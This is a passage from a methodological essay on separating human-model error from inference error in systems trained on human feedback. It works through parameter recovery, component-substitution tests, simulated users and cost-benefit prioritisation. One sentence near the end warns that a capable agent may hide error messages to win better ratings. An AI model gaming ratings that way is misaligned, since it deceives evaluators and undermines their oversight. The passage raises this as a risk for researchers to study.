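Before building anything, a team can fix the new parameter at several values, refit the other parameters each time, and compare how well the model fits. If the fit never gets worse, the parameter is not identifiable, and more data of the same kind will not help estimate it.

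The refitting is essential. Xu and colleagues report that an earlier version of their test changed the assumed strength of the judge's taste for elaboration without refitting the quality of each answer. The fit became much worse, which made the taste look identifiable when it wasn't.

Another check is parameter recovery, described in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*. Researchers simulate people with known parameters, fit the model to their choices and compare the estimates with the known values. In the paper's example, each simulated person chose 1,000 times between two slot machines, one paying out 20% of the time and the other 80%. The model had two parameters, a learning rate and the reliability β. Estimates of β were good when β was between about 1 and 10. They were worse outside that range, partly because all very high values of β produce nearly the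 same behaviour. Estimates of the learning rate were also worse outside that range.

A parameter may be easy to estimate for some people and hard for others, so the simulations should cover the range of values found in real people. If the estimates of two parameters are correlated but their true values are not, errors in one estimate are offsetting errors in the other.

Good recovery shows that the method works in the best case, when people behave exactly as the model assumes, but real people are more complicated.

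### Step 3: simulate people and replace one component at a time

With simulated people, the team knows the true reward and can give the learner a correct human model. If the task is small, the team can also use exact inference. Testing both corrections takes four runs: the current system, the system with each component corrected separately, and the system with both corrected. Everything else, including the number of labels, should stay the same.

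When nobody can build an exact component, people can sometimes do its job. The captioning system had three parts. A detector listed words for a photograph, a language model wrote 500 candidate captions from those words without seeing the photograph, and a reranker chose the best one. Crowdworkers corrected the output of each part for 1,000 photographs, and the researchers fed the corrections back into the system.

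| Corrected part | Satisfactory captions | Cost of the corrections |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | – |
| Detector | 68.0% | $450 |
| Language model | 59.3% | $900 |
| Reranker | 73.6% | $250 |
| All three | 86.9% | $1,600 |

Rating the captions cost another $250. The designers had expected the detector to matter most, but correcting the reranker helped more.

Replacing a component with a perfect substitute shows the most a team could gain by improving it, but a real improvement will usually achieve less. The paper suggests applying only some of the corrections to see how much a realistic improvement would help.

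Replacing one component at a time can also understate that component's importance. When workers corrected only the activities in the detector's list, satisfaction fell slightly, to 57.1%, because the language model could not always turn the correct activities into sensible sentences. For one photograph, workers removed a computer that the detector had wrongly listed. The language model then gave too low a probability to a teddy bear wearing glasses and wrote about a person instead, which made the caption worse.

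This method requires people to read and correct what passes between components, so it cannot repair a probe's activations. Other methods need no perfect substitute. *SETA* (2026) attributes a share of the system's failures to each component, according to how strongly the component's own failures are associated with them. *Quantifying contribution and propagation of error from computational steps* (2019) measures the error of an image classifier when the choice of one component is left open instead of optimised. Neither method directly shows how much a better component would help. A component may fail along with the system only because both received the same bad input.

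### Where simulated people differ from real ones

The choice of simulated people can decide the result in advance. If they follow the simple human model exactly, there is no human-model error, so all the error is attributed to inference. If they follow the richer model exactly, the test shows the largest improvement that model could bring. A fairer test also includes people whom neither model describes.

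Researchers now often use language models to simulate people, but the resemblance is limited. Zhou and colleagues compared 31 simulated users with human participants on how they talked, reacted to mistakes and rated the agent, and on how often the agent succeeded. The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100 for resemblance to the participants, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The simulated users were too cooperative, gave all their information at the start and seldom objected to the agent's mistakes. Agents succeeded more often with them than with real people. More capable models were not reliably more lifelike, and four models trained to imitate people scored between 46.9 and 67.2.

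*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the user. Simulated users made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. The simulated users were least representative of speakers of African American Vernacular English or Indian English.

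Simulators like these will probably understate human-model error, because they lack much of the confusion and reticence that a richer human model would have to describe. It is less clear how much this matters for the finished system. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes itself as the first systematic study of how the choice of simulator affects a trained assistant's ability to work with real people.

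An easy safeguard is to compare simulated and real people on a few simple measures that don't depend on any human model, such as how often they contradict an earlier answer.

### Step 4: plot the loss against the number of labels

Estimation error shrinks as labels accumulate, but the error from a wrong human model generally does not. Suppose the loss is 12 with 1,000 labels, 9 with 4,000 and 7.5 with 16,000. Each fourfold increase in labels reduces the loss by half as much as the last, which fits a floor of 6 plus an error proportional to 1/√n. If that fit holds, the loss would still be 6.75 with 64,000 labels, so the team should try to lower the floor by improving the human model instead of buying more labels. Three points cannot distinguish a floor from a slow decline, so the team should check the prediction with a fourth.

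The plot does not show what causes the floor. When Xu and colleagues used biased judges without correcting for the bias, more comparisons did not help them find more of the best answers, because the model of the judge was wrong. In Zolnouri and Cayci's error bound, the floor comes from the learner's inaccurate beliefs. A network that is too small can also cause a floor.

The team can separate these explanations by repeating the plot with simulated people who follow the assumed human model exactly. If the floor remains, the machinery is causing at least part of it. If the floor disappears, the human model is the more likely cause, provided the simulated task is as hard as the real one.

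Reducing the belief error, ε, can also make more labels worth collecting. In the bound by Zolnouri and Cayci, the number of comparisons needed to bring the statistical error down to the size of the floor is roughly proportional to 1/ε, so halving ε about doubles that number.

### Step 5: vary the human model

Next, the team keeps the data and machinery fixed and changes the human model. It might try a different β, regret instead of partial return, or an evaluator who misses some flaws. If the trained system behaves much the same under all of them, choosing between them is not urgent. If it behaves very differently, the choice matters, but this test doesn't show which model is right.

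Results also change from run to run, as they did in the road-crossing study, so the team needs several runs with each human model before it can attribute a difference to the model.

A stable result can be misleading if all the models share a mistake. For example, trying ten values of β will not reveal that the evaluator never saw a failed installation. Weak training can also produce a misleadingly stable result, because every human model will seem equally good if the policy barely moves from its starting point.

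### Step 6: compare the gain per unit of cost

Suppose the four runs in step 3 gave these losses:

| | Current human model | Corrected human model |
|---|---|---|
| **Current machinery** | 20 | 14 |
| **Corrected machinery** | 8 | 0 |

Correcting only the human model removes 6 points, and correcting only the machinery removes 12. Correcting both removes 20, and the 2 points beyond the sum of 18 are the interaction between the corrections. Correcting the human model therefore removes 8 points if the machinery has already been corrected, and correcting the machinery removes 14 if the human model has already been corrected.

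Averaging over the possible orders divides the interaction between the components. The human model's share is (6 + 8)/2 = 7 points and the machinery's is (12 + 14)/2 = 13, for a total of 20. *DAAF* (2026) uses the same kind of average, over randomly sampled orders, to trace failures in language-model agents. It notes that testing each replacement only against the original system can miss some effects.

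Suppose that correcting the human model takes one month and correcting the machinery takes three. Correcting the human model reduces the loss by 6 points per month of work, and correcting the machinery reduces it by 4, so the human model comes first even though its error is smaller. Over the four months, the loss is then 20 for one month and 14 for three, an average of 15.5. In the opposite order, it is 20 for three months and 8 for one, an average of 17.

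If correcting the machinery took exactly twice as long as correcting the human model, the order would make no difference, because correcting the machinery also brings twice the immediate gain. The 2-point interaction does not change this, since those points arrive only when both corrections are finished. The averaged shares of 7 and 13 would put the tie at a ratio of about 1.9, so they are better for dividing credit than for choosing what to correct next.

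Gain per month is a poor guide if the money may run out. A team with funding for exactly three months could reduce the loss to 8 by correcting the machinery. If it started with the human model, the loss would be 14 when the funding ended, with the machinery only partly corrected. Research costs are also hard to predict, so a small lead in gain per month should not decide which error to reduce first.

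### Step 7: refit and retest the components together

After each change, the team should refit any settings it tuned around the old component and then measure the remaining gains again, because the gain from one component can depend on which others are present. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five additions to a language-model agent: planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and reflection on its own work. On questions that required combining several facts, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.233 out of 1 with tools alone and 0.177 with all five additions, averaged over ten runs.

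The effect of an addition could also depend on model size. Adding reflection to tools lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score by 0.072 in one run, but raised a 70-billion-parameter model's score by the same amount. A substitution test on a small model may therefore give the wrong result for a larger one.

Liu concludes that choosing additions one at a time is unreliable, because some that hurt on their own helped in certain combinations. Yet a formula that gives each addition a fixed effect explained 92% of the variation in the smaller model's scores. This is probably because tools made most of the difference, with average scores of 0.204 with them and 0.043 without. A formula can capture that large effect and still miss the small ones that determine the best combination. Some of the reversals from hurting to helping may also be noise, because scores for the same combination typically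 varied by about 0.04 between runs.

Testing every combination of ten components would take 1,024 runs, but a team with a human model and two or three other components needs only eight or sixteen.

### Collecting the data differently

A team can also change how it collects data while keeping the same human model and inference method. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that even a developer with a perfect model of how people choose might want answers that fit a different model, because that model allows a simpler algorithm or needs fewer labels.

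In the example above, suppose rewording the question would take half a month and lower the loss from 20 to 16. That is 8 points per month, so rewording should come first. The team would then have to remeasure the other gains, because rewording would have removed some of the human-model error.

The new data must contain the information that was missing. A common remedy for biased judges is to show them each pair of answers in both orders and take a majority vote. In tests by Xu and colleagues, the share of the best answers found stayed at 0.61 with this remedy, because the judges preferred elaborate answers in either order. The researchers did detect that preference by pairing terse and elaborate versions of the same answer.

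The way a team collects data may also change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite evidence that annotators change their answers when they believe the answers will train a system, and sometimes override their own judgment to teach it a norm. A new collection procedure can therefore introduce a human-model error that the old one did not have.

### Which error deserves long-term effort

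Combining a simple human model with good inference machinery has practical advantages. A simple model has few parameters to fit, and a fitted β already provides much of the benefit of some richer models. Engineers can check the machinery on small problems with known answers, while a human model is harder to check because nobody knows people's true reward. Better machinery can also help whichever human model a team chooses later. Shah and colleagues expected better trainable planners to improve both of their algorithms and so make it more worthwhile to learn people's biases.

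The main argument for working on human models is that their errors do not shrink with more data or computing power, while inference error often does. Suppose human-model error is 6 points, inference error is 12, and general progress halves inference error every year. The two are equal after one year, and inference error is 3 after two. If a better human model takes two years to develop, a team that always works on the larger error will start developing it a year late.

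A more capable agent can also do more harm with a wrong model of people, because it will probably discover strategies that a weak agent may never find, such as hiding error messages to get better ratings.

Liu provides some evidence that problems with machinery fade as models improve. On the same questions, the best combination beat the full set of additions by 32% for the smaller Llama model, 19% for the larger one and less than 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5. This evidence is weak because the models differ in more than capability and only the 32% figure comes from repeated runs.

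However, some inference error will persist. Estimation error depends on human labels, which more computing power does not make cheaper. Models of people can also improve, and language models can already help estimate when a bias has influenced someone's judgment.

For its next project, a team should usually reduce the error that gives the largest gain for the resources spent, which will often mean improving the inference machinery. Long-term research should give more weight to errors in the human model that stronger optimisation will exploit, especially mistakes about what evaluators can see. Much of that work will have to go into collecting data that reveal these errors, because a richer human model cannot correct them without such data.
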